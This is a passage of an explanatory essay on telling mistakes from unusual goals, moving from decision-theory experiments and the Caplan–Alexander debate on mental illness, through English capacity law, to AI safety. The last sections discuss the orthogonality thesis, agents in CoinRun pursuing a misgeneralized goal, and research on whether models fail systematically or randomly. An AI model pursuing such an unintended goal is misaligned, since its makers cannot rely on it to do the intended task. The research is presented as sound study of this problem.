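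For example, one of their lotteries gives a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros, a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros and otherwise nothing. A second gives the same chance of 30 euros but only a 38 per cent chance of 9 euros, so it looks worse. But the same random number decides what both lotteries pay, and for a fifth of the numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays 30 euros. Somebody who hates regret may choose the second lottery to avoid getting nothing when the other choice would have paid 30 euros.

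Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as intentional if the person still broke the axiom at the end and did not want it to choose for them, and as a mistake if the person corrected the violation and ended up accepting the axiom. Among 237 participants, about 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. For transitivity, the share was 73 per cent, but it fell to 43 per cent when they included only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done.

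The 70 per cent figure may be too high, because people who never thought much about an axiom and changed nothing would also count as breaking it intentionally. But in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, people had changed their minds about the axiom, which suggests that many of them were paying attention.

The researchers also gave 112 other people the same lotteries with the payoffs listed in order. None of them chose the plainly worse lottery, although about half of the main group had done so at least once. The simpler display may have prevented that choice by removing the source of confusion or by removing the reason for regret, since it also hid what the other lottery would have paid.

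### Whether there is a true preference to find

When people do not correct themselves, economists often try to work out what they would have chosen if they had reasoned properly. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser inside a shell of human psychology. Removing the effects of inattention, ignorance and weak self-control is supposed to reveal this agent's preferences. But nobody has explained how such an agent would work or why we should expect to find one.

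In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back typically valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit according to which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then give him unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how good the fruit is for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still have no way of deciding whether health or enjoyment matters more, and may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front. They see no principle of good reasoning that he would break by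 taking it. If they are right, Joe has no true preference for either food underlying his habit.

The objection also applies to Alice. The program built by Evans and colleagues treats her undiscounted preference for the café as what she really wants, and her discounting as a bias. We could instead say that she prefers the café at a distance and doughnuts up close. Infante and colleagues are more willing to see someone as divided in this way if she repeatedly tries and fails to give up a drug, because she herself struggles against one of the two preferences. Unlike Alice's walk, Beth's detour is evidence of such a struggle.

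The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticized, agrees with them that there is no inner rational agent but denies that his argument needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge as soon as it is over. He argues that we can reasonably say she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, because this fits best with the rest of what she believes and wants. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized, but they still think his example depends on an inner agent.

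Hausman's answer seems right about this woman, since her regret and her concern for her health are as much part of her psychology as the binges. It helps less with people whose attitudes we could make consistent in several ways. A student who values a mug at $7.12 or $3.12, depending on how we ask, could settle on either figure or one in between, just as the tyrant could become coherent by giving up his throne or by killing his rival.

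Joe has no settled preference between the two options, so he is neither making a mistake nor pursuing an unusual goal. He would still take whichever was at the front if we told him everything about nutrition, and an observer might wrongly conclude from this that he cares about the position of food for its own sake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. They think it safe to assume that customers would rather pay less when competing companies sell identical energy, so a customer who pays more because the tariffs confused him has made a mistake. The collector who misreads the price list is much like this customer. But this reasoning assumes that customers do not care who supplies them, and a man who pays extra to avoid a company he hates has made no mistake.

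## Unusual wants in psychiatry and the law of consent to treatment

If a man pays extra for electricity because he hates the cheaper company, his friends may find him odd, but nobody would think he needs a doctor. If another man drinks until he loses his job and his family, a psychiatrist may diagnose a mental disorder. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks both men are acting on unusual preferences, and that the diagnosis is a moral judgement expressed in medical language.

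### Mental illness as unusual preference

Caplan took the idea from Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who spent more than 40 years arguing that mental illness is a myth. Szasz accepted that some people behave very strangely and that many struggle to cope. But he thought calling them ill disguised a moral conflict between them and the people around them.

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, restated this in the terms economists use for consumers. A budget constraint limits what a person can have, and her preferences determine what she picks within that limit. She may have no Ferrari because she can't afford one or because she would rather have something else. Caplan argues that physical illness works like a lack of money. Paralysis reduces the distance a person can walk to zero, and flu lowers her top speed. Most mental illnesses, he thinks, change only what a person wants to do.

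Caplan's simplest example is the alcoholic, who has an unusually strong preference for drink over other goods, including his career and family. Most people would choose differently, but Caplan doesn't think this makes the alcoholic irrational. He describes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a strong taste for variety, and remarks that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. He adds that people with mental disorders typically have consistent preferences, so a decision theorist who looks only for inconsistency would not call them irrational.

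Delusions are harder for him. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds against the evidence, and we can criticise such a belief without knowing what the person wants. Caplan replies that people also have preferences about what to believe. Psychiatrists do not count a belief as a delusion if the person's culture ordinarily accepts it, as with religious doctrines. Caplan infers that religious believers are able to weigh evidence but choose to relax their standards, because faith gives them a sense of identity and meaning. He suspects that a man who thinks the FBI is watching him has done the same, since the FBI would only bother to watch somebody important. (He accepts that people cannot choose whether to hallucinate, though he doubts many reports of hallucinations.)

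The comparison with religion may prove less than Caplan wants. If believers hold their doctrines against the evidence, we could conclude that they are irrational too, instead of concluding that the man who fears the FBI is rational. Even if he enjoys feeling important, his false belief can still lead him to make choices that work against his other goals.

For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test", which asks whether we could change a person's behaviour purely by changing his incentives. If an alcoholic would stop drinking if someone pointed a gun at him, then he was able to stop and preferred not to. By contrast, no threat will make a paralysed man walk. Caplan points out that much milder incentives often work. Many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will stop for a moderate payment. Some psychiatric hospitals reward patients with tokens that they can exchange for snacks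 or magazines, and the patients then wash more, make fewer threats and talk less about their delusions.

### Alice, Bob and the relapsing alcoholic

In his 2015 reply, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a woman called Alice who drifts between part-time jobs. She often calls in sick because she has no energy, can't concentrate when she does go in, and spends most of her time at home in bed. Her psychiatrist diagnoses ADHD and depression. Alexander also describes Bob, an executive who usually works 14 hours a day and trains for a marathon in the evenings. This week Bob has flu, so he can't concentrate, goes home after lunch and lies in bed.

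Alice and Bob would both like to work hard and stay active, and this week they behave alike. Yet Caplan would say that Alice has different preferences and Bob faces a constraint. Alexander concludes that Caplan classifies them by his assumptions about the causes, not by their behavior. The causes may even be similar. According to one theory of depression, the immune system sends the brain the same signals to rest that it sends during an infection.

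Alexander also points out that about 95 per cent of people who see a psychiatrist as outpatients, and about half of those who enter psychiatric hospitals, do so by choice. If psychiatry were mainly a way to control people with unpopular wants, we wouldn't expect so many patients to choose it.

Caplan suggested that alcoholics express regret because it helps them avoid blame. Alexander replies with the case of a man who drinks for years, quits, and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. Then he has a bad day, gets drunk, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. After doctors save him, he goes back to his meetings. It would be very strange to want this sequence of events, because if he secretly preferred drinking all along, he has kept up a years-long pretence to excuse a single evening.

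Weakness of will explains this man's behavior better than an unusual goal does. His three years of meetings are evidence that he wants to stay sober, much as Beth's long detour around the doughnut shop was evidence that she wanted to eat at the café.

### Goals and urges

Caplan replied in January 2020 that he had claimed only that "a large fraction" of mental illness is unusual preference. In his view, flu reduces both a person's ability to work and his desire to, while someone who is merely sick of his job loses only the desire. As evidence of reduced ability, he reports that he can lift less weight when he is ill. He asks whether Alexander would react differently if a patient seeking help said she was tired of her self-destructive preferences. He also compares the relapsing alcoholic to Judas, whom nobody considers ill just because he betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself.

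Caplan is right that remorse and a wish to change do not prove that someone is ill. But he accepts that people can act on preferences they would rather not have. In a 2019 post on Econlib, an economics website, he called a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. He thinks many alcoholics would press a button to get rid of their craving but, given the craving, still prefer to drink. He says almost everyone wishes they were less lazy or more patient, and this doesn't make them sick.

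Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, first rejects the point about lifting weights, since hardly anyone with flu minds the effect on their lifting. He then lists physical illnesses whose symptoms would count as preferences by Caplan's test. Shingles made him scratch himself constantly, but he would have stopped at gunpoint. A person with a migraine lies in a dark room and moans, but would go to a loud party to avoid being killed. If drinking is only a preference because a threat could stop it, then so are scratching and moaning.

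Alexander thinks meta-preferences are useful here. He calls a preference a goal if the person endorses it, and an urge if she would rather not have it. In his simplified model, the brain acts on the strongest of its competing preferences. The table follows one imaginary drinker, using numbers Alexander made up.

| What happens | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
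| He cares about his work and family and has no urge to drink | 100 | 0 | Sober |
| Risky genes and severe anxiety give him a strong urge | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes a drug that reduces the urge and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| He gets therapy, a warning from his boss, a book on self-control and a $20,000 deposit that he will lose if he drinks | 190 | 180 | Sober |
| A friend dies and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

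Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander gives the fear of death a strength of 9,999. If we add this to the man's reasons for staying sober, he stays sober in every row. But the gun changed the numbers, so this doesn't show that he would have resisted without it.

Caplan could accept the whole table, because it describes a man with preferences of various strengths who responds to incentives. To tell which preference is his goal and which is the urge, we need to know which one he endorses, and the numbers don't show that. The two writers therefore disagree mainly about whether an urge that somebody wants to lose can be an illness, and we can't settle that by seeing how people respond to threats.

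Alexander admits that endorsement is not a complete answer either. A gay person in a strict religious community may wish to be straight. Someone of normal weight may want to be as thin as a supermodel and see her normal hunger as an unwelcome urge. Alexander doesn't want to call homosexuality or normal hunger a disease, and thinks no tidy definition will cover every case.

In 2023 Caplan pressed Alexander on this, arguing that either no preference is a disease or homosexuality could be one. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander answers that people always rely on values when they decide what to call a disease, and that they agree about cancer only because almost nobody wants to cough up blood and die. This concedes to Szasz that diagnoses contain value judgements, but it doesn't follow that patients chose their condition. People disagree about whether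 Down's syndrome is a disease, but nobody on either side thinks it is voluntary.

Caplan has not changed his mind. In *How Szasz Helps*, he adds that if Szasz's view is a lie, it seems to be a noble one. He prints a letter from a reader whose anxiety and compulsive checking eased after he began to see them as his own preferences. We can't tell from one letter how often this happens. The reader's case also fits Alexander's model well, since he had other goals that his checking obstructed.

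### What a threat can reveal

If a threat gets someone to do something, he was physically able to do it at that moment. This rules out explanations like paralysis, but it does not show that he could keep doing it. Kevin Corcoran, writing on Econlib in 2023, objected that Caplan assumes people can do for their whole lives whatever they can do at gunpoint. Alexander asks his readers to hold their breath. At each moment they will probably feel that they could hold it for one more second, but no reward could get them to three minutes. He sees no point at which a preference for breathing turns into a constraint.

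Caplan claims that the symptoms of mental illness, unlike those of diabetes, can respond to incentives instantly. A reader of his 2019 post who had worked in a psychiatric hospital gave a counterexample. A doctor told a depressed patient that he would approve her discharge once they could have a conversation without her crying. She wanted to leave, but it took her several more days to talk with him for 15 minutes without crying.

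A threat that fails is harder to interpret. Alexander describes a psychotic man who believes he is invincible and keeps attacking the police after they warn him that they will shoot. The threat fails because he doesn't believe that bullets can hurt him, not because he is unable to stop in the way that a paralysed man is unable to walk. In 2006 Caplan wrote that when a threat has no effect, the person very probably can't do what we are asking. But Corcoran quotes a later footnote in which Caplan says only that a failed threat "leaves the possibility open". On that weaker version, a failed threat barely counts against Caplan's theory, although a successful one supports it.

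How people respond to threats is also a poor guide to what they believe. Caplan notes that the mathematician John Nash, who had paranoid schizophrenia, behaved more normally when he wanted to avoid hospital or get out of it. Caplan argues that if Nash had truly believed he was a godlike figure, he would have expected to free himself whenever he liked. Alexander replies that he is sure Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but would say otherwise to escape electric shocks. Similarly, Nash could have believed he had a secret mission and also known that his doctors did not believe in it.

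The most serious problem is that a person's response to a threat doesn't show whether he made a mistake or has an unusual goal. Suppose we order each stamp collector into the cheaper shop at gunpoint. The man who wants blue stamps, the man who misread the prices and the man who was avoiding the rain will all go. This shows that they could have gone there before, but not why they didn't. Caplan moves from "he could have done otherwise" to "he preferred not to", which treats whatever a person does as what he wants. Caplan has denied being a behaviourist, and says that orthodox believers in mental illness are the ones who can't imagine people genuinely wanting to do weird things. Some people surely do, but we need other evidence to find out which ones.

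### The legal test of capacity

Doctors in England and Wales often have to decide quickly whether to respect a patient's refusal of treatment. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, they must assume that she has capacity, the ability to make the decision for herself, unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her do so. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, this could include finding an expert to help her express her views. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise.

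Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one of the following:

1. understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice;
2. retain it, though a short time may be enough;
3. use or weigh it in making the decision;
4. communicate the decision by any means.

Her inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, so a healthy person who makes a careless choice doesn't lose the right to make it.

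None of the four abilities requires a person to want the right things. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could understand how much his operation would hurt, remember it, and tell the surgeon to book it for a Tuesday. The only doubt is whether he *weighs* the pain. He might say that he considered it and gave it no weight, while his doctor might say that he is unable to give it any. In 2015, a judge in London had to decide between two such descriptions of a real patient.

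### The woman who refused dialysis

The patient, known as C, learned in 2014 that she had breast cancer. She later tried to kill herself, and survived with failing kidneys. She refused dialysis, without which she would almost certainly die. The treatment would probably keep her alive, though there was a growing chance that she would need it for the rest of her life. The judge, quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015), called the case "difficult and finely balanced".

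C's reasons struck many people as strange. Morr & Co's *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and Anor* quotes the judge's description of a life that revolved around "her looks, men, material possessions and 'living the high life'". She valued youth and beauty, and wanted a life that "sparkles", in her word. She feared growing old with less money, never getting her sparkle back, and facing lasting illness and years of treatment.

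The hospital argued that her refusal revealed a state of mind that made her incapable under the Act, and in particular that she could not use or weigh the fact that she would probably recover (UK Human Rights Blog, *The “socialite” who rejected life saving treatment*, 2015).

The judge, MacDonald (2015), disagreed. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, he started from the principle that anyone with capacity may accept or refuse medical treatment. He decided that the hospital had not proved that C, who died later that month, lacked capacity. She knew that her chances were good, but she gave this less weight than most people would. He accepted that others might find her decision unreasonable or even immoral, but said that this was not evidence of incapacity.

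The judge didn't need to hold the Humean view, although this looks like a legal version of it. He could have believed that C had every reason to live and still thought that nobody else was entitled to decide for her. The law protects people who are wrong about what matters as well as people who merely have unusual tastes.

The judge described her values in detail, which may seem odd if they were her own business. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers defended him, saying that he had to examine her whole personality to assess her capacity. Her refusal came so soon after a suicide attempt that a passing depression might have caused it, but it fitted the way she had always lived, which made it more likely that she was acting on a settled goal. Judges can't insist on such a record in every case, because people sometimes change their minds about what matters, and some patients become ill before they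 are old enough to have much of a record.

### Reasoning well about being thin

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat until they are dangerously underweight, and usually have an intense fear of gaining weight. Some refuse treatment even though they know they could die. Anorexia often begins in adolescence, so there may be no adult values from before the illness to compare the refusal with.

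Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart (2003), in *Competence to refuse treatment in anorexia nervosa*, studied ten female patients aged 13 to 21. The patients generally did well on a standard structured interview that scores how well people understand their illness and treatment, recognise that the information applies to them, reason about their options and express a choice. But when the researchers let them talk more freely, some said that being thin mattered more to them than anything else, including staying alive. One said she had not really wanted to die, but losing weight was the main thing.

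In 2006 the three researchers and Ray Fitzpatrick discussed the findings further in *Competence to Make Treatment Decisions in Anorexia Nervosa*. They reported that some patients did have difficulty thinking, but argued that changes in values could also undermine a patient's ability to decide, and that the usual tests would miss this.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common such values are. In a larger Dutch study from 2016, Isis Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with severe anorexia, and clinicians judged that about a third had reduced capacity. By ordinary clinical standards, then, most of these women could make their own decisions about treatment.

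Caplan's test is of little use here. A patient might eat a large meal if someone threatened to kill her sister, but this would show only that she can swallow food, which nobody doubted. Alexander's distinction also gives an awkward answer. If a patient endorses her wish to be thin and resents being hungry, then thinness is her goal and hunger is the urge, which implies that her illness is her appetite.

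### Whether "pathological values" count against capacity

Tan and her colleagues used the term "pathological values" for values that come from a mental disorder, and suggested that these could make a patient incapable of refusing treatment even if she reasons well. Under this proposal, capacity depends on where the value came from, not how strange it is. C could therefore keep her right to refuse, because she had loved the high life long before she was ill, while a girl who started to value thinness above life only when she developed anorexia might not.

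Some patients value thinness much less after they recover, and are glad they had treatment. This supports the proposal, though less strongly than it may seem. Miles's pill would make a father want to murder his children and leave him content afterwards, but his contentment would not show that he had been wrong to love them. The evidence is stronger if a patient regains the particular interests and friendships she cared about before she became ill.

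Critics object that the proposal is circular. Psychiatrists diagnose anorexia partly from a patient's fear of gaining weight and the importance she attaches to her shape. If they then call those values pathological because she has anorexia, they are relying on a diagnosis that was itself based partly on the values. Szasz made a similar complaint about psychiatry in general. Doctors can partly answer the objection by citing evidence that doesn't depend on her values, such as the physical effects of starvation, and by considering whether her priorities changed as her weight fell.

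Another difficulty is that an illness can leave people with values that nobody wants to overrule. Someone may come out of a severe depression caring more about other people and less about money. If she then refuses a treatment because it would bankrupt her family, the origin of her generosity is no reason to ignore her. The philosopher Demian Whiting argued in 2009 that a patient can have pathological values and still have capacity. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who helped design the interview that Tan used, thought that doctors could deal with many of these cases by asking whether the patient appreciates her situation. For example, a patient may be able to repeat that starvation kills people but not believe that it could kill her. Doctors can point out this false belief without judging what she wants.

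This doesn't help with a patient who fully believes that she will die and would still rather be thin. English judges have usually dealt with such cases through the requirement that a patient be able to use or weigh information. In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), the judge, Peter Jackson, ruled that a 32-year-old woman with anorexia lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight made her unable to weigh the advantages of eating. He compared her compulsion to avoid calories to a card that trumps all others.

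Putting one thing above everything else can't be enough to show that a patient lacks capacity. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion whatever the consequences, and English law allows an adult with capacity to do so. The Witness's choices follow the same pattern as those of a woman who refuses food out of fear, since both put one thing above life every time. A judge can treat them differently only if there is other evidence, for example that a disorder produces the woman's fear, or that she is terrified of food even when she is trying to eat.

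MacDonald's summary of the principles in C's case was influential for some years, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy describes it as "then-authoritative". In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges should first ask whether the person is unable to make the decision, and only then whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. A diagnosis of anorexia therefore can't settle the matter at the start. But judges can't use the order of the questions to distinguish a patient who gives her life little weight from one who is unable to give it more.

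A finding of incapacity also doesn't mean that doctors must force treatment on the patient. They must act in her best interests, taking her wishes and feelings into account. In 2020 another judge, Jennifer Roberts, ruled in *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB* that a 28-year-old woman who had been ill with anorexia for many years lacked the capacity to make decisions about tube feeding, but that feeding her by force would not be in her best interests.

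## Artificial agents: low ability or an unintended goal

The judge in C's case could compare her refusal with the rest of her life. An artificial agent usually has no such past, and nobody can assume that it wants what people want. When it does something its makers did not intend, they have to work out whether it failed at the task or was pursuing a different goal. Many writers on AI safety think an extremely intelligent machine could want almost anything, so the agent's general intelligence may not help them decide.

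### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this idea the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal axes on a graph meet at a right angle, so a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as two such axes, and claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

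By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He also adds several qualifications:

- A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated goals.
- An agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is properly connected to the way it makes decisions, which may itself take some intelligence.
- A machine that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.
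- The thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choice.

Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human values. So even if any goal is possible, designers may not be able to simply pick one.

He compares his thesis with Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. (This is different from the Humean view about whether goals can be irrational.) If Hume was right, a machine could not acquire a new final goal just by learning something. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs could produce, or it might become very intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would move it.

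Bostrom also takes no side on whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. The man could still be intelligent, since he could be an excellent planner. Bostrom wants to predict what a machine will do, and he thinks its planning skill is more relevant for this than whether it is rational by Parfit's standard.

### A formula for intelligence

Two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula. An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. The formula is:

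Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more.

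In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that the rewards never total more than 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so V is 0.5. If the shortest program for the game were 10 bits long, its weight would be 1/1,024, and the game would add about 0.0005 to the agent's score.

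The weight the formula gives a task doesn't depend on whether the task is worth doing. A game that rewards counting blades of grass gets the same weight as an equally simple game that rewards curing a disease. If the disease game needs a longer program, it gets less weight.

However, the formula penalises an agent for having an odd goal. Suppose an agent says "two heads" in every round because it likes saying so. It achieves its own goal perfectly, but it is right only a quarter of the time, so V is 0.25, half of what the other agent gets. Legg and Hutter assume that every agent is trying to maximise its reward, and count the pursuit of any other goal as poor performance. So an odd goal that the environment doesn't reward can lower an agent's intelligence on their definition, but not on Bostrom's.

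The measure is also hard to use. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", which means a computer can approach the true score but never finish calculating it.

Another dispute is over giving simple environments more weight, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor. They point out that intelligence tests reward people for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could reverse the ranking of the same two agents.

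### How much of the thesis is true by definition

If intelligence is only skill at means-ends reasoning, then by definition a machine's wanting stamps gives us no reason to think it less intelligent. But this doesn't show that an intelligent machine that wants stamps could exist. Height and weight are also defined independently, yet some combinations of them don't occur in people, such as a height of three metres and a weight of ten kilograms.

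Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's goals, argues in *General purpose intelligence* that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He accepts that the claim would be false without these two limits. An agent that wants to be an idiot is unlikely to become or remain intelligent, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function.

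Armstrong says this "seems trivially true" for ideal agents. Hutter had already described AIXI, a theoretical agent that pursues any utility function we give it at least about as well as any other agent could. But no real computer could run AIXI. Armstrong therefore asks us to imagine an agent like AIXI that has some odd goal and designs a machine to achieve it, using only what our world allows. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

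Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal it would fail. Armstrong lists what else they must accept about that goal:

- A human society with vast resources and a million years to work on the problem could not build an efficient machine that pursued it.
- No course of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce such a machine.
- A rich and determined society could not effectively pursue the goal itself.

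This shows how much a critic has to believe, but it does not prove that the imaginary designer would succeed. Armstrong thinks we may accept the thesis until somebody names a goal for which it fails and explains why. That seems fair for counting sand, since a well-funded society could organise a count.

Armstrong has another argument, about machines roughly as clever as people. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. We could build the gunman and his victim into a single machine, which would then pursue any task that the gunman part could check. But the victim part would want only to survive and would do the task as a means to that, so the machine as a whole would produce odd results without clearly wanting them for their own sake. Armstrong replies that if the victim were anything like a human, it would soon adopt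 the task as its own.

### Whether a clever machine would see that its goal is pointless

Miles gave another reply to viewers who thought a truly intelligent machine would lose interest in stamps. He asked how good it would have to become at predicting the results of its messages before it started feeding the hungry instead. Armstrong quotes a similar question about how well a chess computer would have to play before it did the same. In both cases, getting better at the task gives the machine no reason to abandon it.

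The chess example is a little too easy, because a chess program considers only chess. A machine that can think about anything could also read Parfit and consider whether stamps are worth wanting, and if Parfit is right, that question has a true answer it could discover.

Bostrom answers that even if there are moral facts, and anybody who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp them fully. The disagreement is then about whether a machine could predict and plan that well without this ability. A person can understand an argument without being moved by it. For example, an atheist who knows the Bible well can predict what a preacher will say next. But examples like this do not show that every possible mind could do this.

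Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligent machines built by people would end up with one of a few goals. The claim requires this to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. A designer who wants stamps, for instance, would try hard to stop his machine from pursuing charity instead. Armstrong finds it more plausible that a few goals are impossible for such machines. He asks why machines that end up with unintended goals should all adopt the same morality, when accidents and faulty engineering could just as easily give them many goals.

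### Skilled play towards the wrong target

In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues described small-scale accidents of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for certain results. In their best-known experiment, agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

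In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later provided more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Yudkowsky's chocolate lover would be doing something similar if he kept gathering car keys after hearing that the chocolate was gone.

These experiments are good evidence against a general loss of ability, because the agents otherwise kept playing well. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, where it had always been in training, but did not show exactly what the agents were pursuing. An agent might be trying to reach the end of the level, or might only have a habit of running right. It might also never have learned to recognise a coin, since it could earn every reward in training without doing so. When the researchers moved the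 coin in a small share of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often, so they could evidently learn the intended target.

### Systematic and random error

The CoinRun agents tended to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of the error made by language models, AI systems that produce text and can also operate software, is systematic in this way. To find out, they usually ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

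error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose we tell three machines to buy 10 stamps.

| What the machine buys | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
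| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". They expect a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal to make mostly systematic errors, like the machine that always buys 13. They call a machine whose errors are mostly random a "hot mess" and compare its failures to industrial accidents.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

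The clearest result was that the random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so this might only have shown that models are erratic on hard questions. The researchers therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had clearly more random error, although they were about as accurate overall. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

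Model size had no such consistent effect. On easy general knowledge questions, the random share fell as the Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest ones it tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple mathematical procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to suggest that models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

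Averaging several answers reduces random error but not bias. When o4-mini's answers to the science questions were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging four left about a quarter of it. The machine that buys 7 or 13 stamps would average close to 10 over enough purchases, but the one that always buys 13 would still average 13.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. They still worry about bias from training a model on a badly chosen objective, and expect this bias to matter more as the other kinds of error shrink.

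### Systematic errors without a wrong goal

The LessWrong writer RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from wanting the wrong thing. The small models in the curved-surface experiment had a lot of bias, but only because they were bad at the task.

The stamp collector with the faulty price guide and the one who wants blue stamps both go to the more expensive shop every time, so an observer who expects them to buy as many stamps as possible would record only bias. Only the absent-minded collector adds much variance. The formula can therefore distinguish occasional slips from steady mistakes, but not steady mistakes from unusual goals.

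Random behaviour does not rule out a goal either. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses unpredictably because she wants to win.

RobertM also points out that error-incoherence is a proportion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

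A reply on the paper's behalf accepted some of this criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially that of superintelligent systems. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, since the experiments measured only whether a model makes the same errors each time.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the paper's single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

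### Strong models and easy questions

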